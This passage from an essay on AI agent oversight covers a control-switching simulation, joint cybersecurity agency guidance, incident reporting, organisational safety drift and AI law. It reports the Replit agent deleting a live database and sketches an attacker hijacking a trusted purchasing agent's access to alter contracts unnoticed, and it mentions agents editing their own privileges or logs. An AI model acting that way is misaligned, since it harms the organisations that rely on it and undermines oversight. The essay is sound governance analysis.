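Instead of a fixed threshold like this, Yan and colleagues use an algorithm that learns from simulated projects how urgently to switch control between the AI and a person. A penalty for each handover discourages it from switching after every error. They tested it on 4,096 simulated projects for each starting point and scored the results on quality, stability and cost, where higher is better. When the AI started in control, the algorithm scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When a person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person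 in charge. A version without the detailed record of when errors happened scored −97.2 when a person started in control, which was worse than leaving the person in charge throughout.

The results depended heavily on the cost of human work. When the AI started in control, raising the fixed cost of human work from 75 to 125 percent of its normal level reduced the share of time under human control from 76 to 14 percent and led to more incidents. An organisation could therefore follow such a rule faithfully and still supervise its agents less and less as AI became cheaper and experts scarcer.

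The simulation also assumes that errors become more frequent but not more harmful, whereas in the pathway the harm from each error grows. If each error in the example cost $10,000, the expected loss would be $1,000 an hour even at the agent's normal error rate, and the person should never hand over the work. A company that gives an agent riskier work but keeps its old threshold for taking back control will act too late.

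A rule triggered by errors gives no protection against a disaster that happens without smaller errors first. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a critical incident may need an immediate override, which their model doesn't include. The rule also requires someone who can still do the work.

### Outside checks

Organisations can choose whether to apply any of these measures to themselves. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom offered outside advice in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May 2026.

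The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations already seem to have gone beyond this advice.

The guidance recommends that organisations increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them, and reduce both after failures. Organisations should also prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself.

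In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its work. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. The stakes rose without anybody deciding to raise them, so a review held only when a manager proposes a new task would have missed the change.

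The agencies recommend rechecking permissions for each action and preventing agents from changing their own privileges or editing the logs. They also recommend requiring several agents to approve moderately risky actions, and both several agents and a person to approve the riskiest ones. But approval by several agents adds little if they share blind spots.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that autonomy should increase only as "confidence and assurance measures mature". Organisations can become confident from a clean record alone, which is how this pathway to catastrophe works, so the advice helps only if they also insist on assurance. The guidance is also voluntary.

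Outside evaluators who work within AI companies could see much more than the public can. METR's access to Anthropic and Apollo Research's access to OpenAI are early examples, though both come with restrictions. These evaluators also can't see how a hospital or a bank changes its use of a model after buying access, so checking that would require an audit of the customer.

Incident reports could help organisations learn from one another's failures while those failures are small, but it is hard to decide which failures they should report. Stix and colleagues class the Replit agent's deletion of a live database as a "deviation" rather than a loss of control, because it did limited damage. They acknowledge that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse failures. If organisations had to report only a serious loss of control, other organisations would miss many of these early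 warnings.

A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 uses a much broader definition, which includes systems that operate beyond the scope people intended. Reports based on that definition would cover most of the 2026 incidents, but there might be so many reports that the important ones would be hard to find.

### Keeping to the rules

An organisation that adopts good rules still has to keep following them when nothing seems wrong. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023) argues that using weaker AI to help align stronger AI poses organisational challenges like this one as well as technical ones, and that an AI laboratory that intends to do this needs a concrete plan for dealing with them.

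A commenter on *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* describes a high-security laboratory where the commenter's wife worked with COVID-19 and other dangerous viruses. The staff had advanced degrees and had completed about a month of safety training and passed an exam. Yet they sometimes put off changing a protective suit's filter or battery when the suit signalled that it needed a new one, and some worked all night without proper sleep. The commenter thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened before. This is a second-hand account of one laboratory, but it closely resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA.

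Stricter rules don't necessarily solve this problem. Another comment, based on conversations with people in biology, suggests that laboratory staff learn to ignore rules they find excessive, such as washing their hands for 15 minutes after a spill, because they conclude that the rules exist to protect the institution from blame. Similarly, a company that requires human approval for every harmless action by an agent could teach its staff to approve everything. This is a good reason to concentrate limits on high-stakes work.

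The comments also summarise *Managing the Unexpected*, a book about organisations that operate reliably in dangerous conditions, such as nuclear power plants. These organisations treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, not as proof that their safeguards work. They also resist putting a new problem into a familiar category. By contrast, NASA treated the damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a routine maintenance problem with its tiles, which led people to underestimate it.

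One commenter doubted that an AI company could sustain such habits, because an organisation can have only one top priority. The commenter argued that a company that put safety first would probably never get established, while any other top priority would too often override safety. The post's author replied that some organisations do manage several things well, but thought that anything outside the leaders' top three priorities was at serious risk of neglect. OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release show that safety can sometimes take precedence, at least after a serious incident.

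### The law

Laws could make these conflicts less severe, because a careful company would not lose customers to a rival that ignored the rules. But the main US state laws on advanced AI apply to the companies that develop models and do little to restrict a customer's decision to give a model more work.

According to Stix and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, its internal use of models that might get round oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers. Neither state law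 requires an electricity company to justify its decision before connecting a released model to its grid.

The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act come closest to governing the expansion itself. The Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose, such as managing critical infrastructure or screening job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks and make human oversight possible, and organisations that use the systems must assign people to oversee them. An organisation that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. An electricity company that moved an agent from answering customers' questions to controlling the grid could therefore face new legal duties even though the model was the same.

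These duties have not yet taken effect. The EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the length of tasks that agents can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold between December 2026 and December 2027.

The rules also have gaps. They exclude systems used only for military purposes, and the list of high-risk uses doesn't include an AI company's research on its own models. The rules don't require new permission for every increase in autonomy either. If a grid agent that used to propose changes starts making them itself, it stays in the same high-risk category, so it might not get a new assessment unless the added autonomy counts as a substantial modification of the system.

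### The costs of restraint

Delay can also do harm. Suppose an AI agent that dispatches ambulances would save ten lives a year, but has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that kills 500 people. Failures would then kill an expected five people a year, so each year of delay leads to five more deaths on balance. If the chance of failure is 3 percent, the expected deaths rise to 15 a year, and each year of delay saves five lives on balance.

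A trial might not show whether the annual risk of such a failure is 1 percent or 3 percent. The agent would have a 97 percent chance of getting through three years without one at the lower risk, and a 91 percent chance at the higher. Officials would have to decide without knowing whether caution would increase or reduce deaths. They could improve their options by making the failure less deadly, for example by keeping enough human dispatchers to take over.

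An AI company that holds back can also help a less careful competitor. In a comment on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a supporter of slowing AI development concedes that if Google DeepMind slowed down and Meta overtook it, Meta would probably use an even worse approach to alignment. The commenter prefers a coordinated global slowdown, which would avoid this problem but require competitors and countries to agree.

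This objection is strongest for companies developing the most advanced AI. It is much weaker for a hospital that waits a year before letting an agent act alone, because the delay doesn't give a careless developer control of more powerful AI. The hospital might still lose money or treat fewer patients.

Some precautions also cost very little, such as requiring a person to approve the few actions that nobody can undo.
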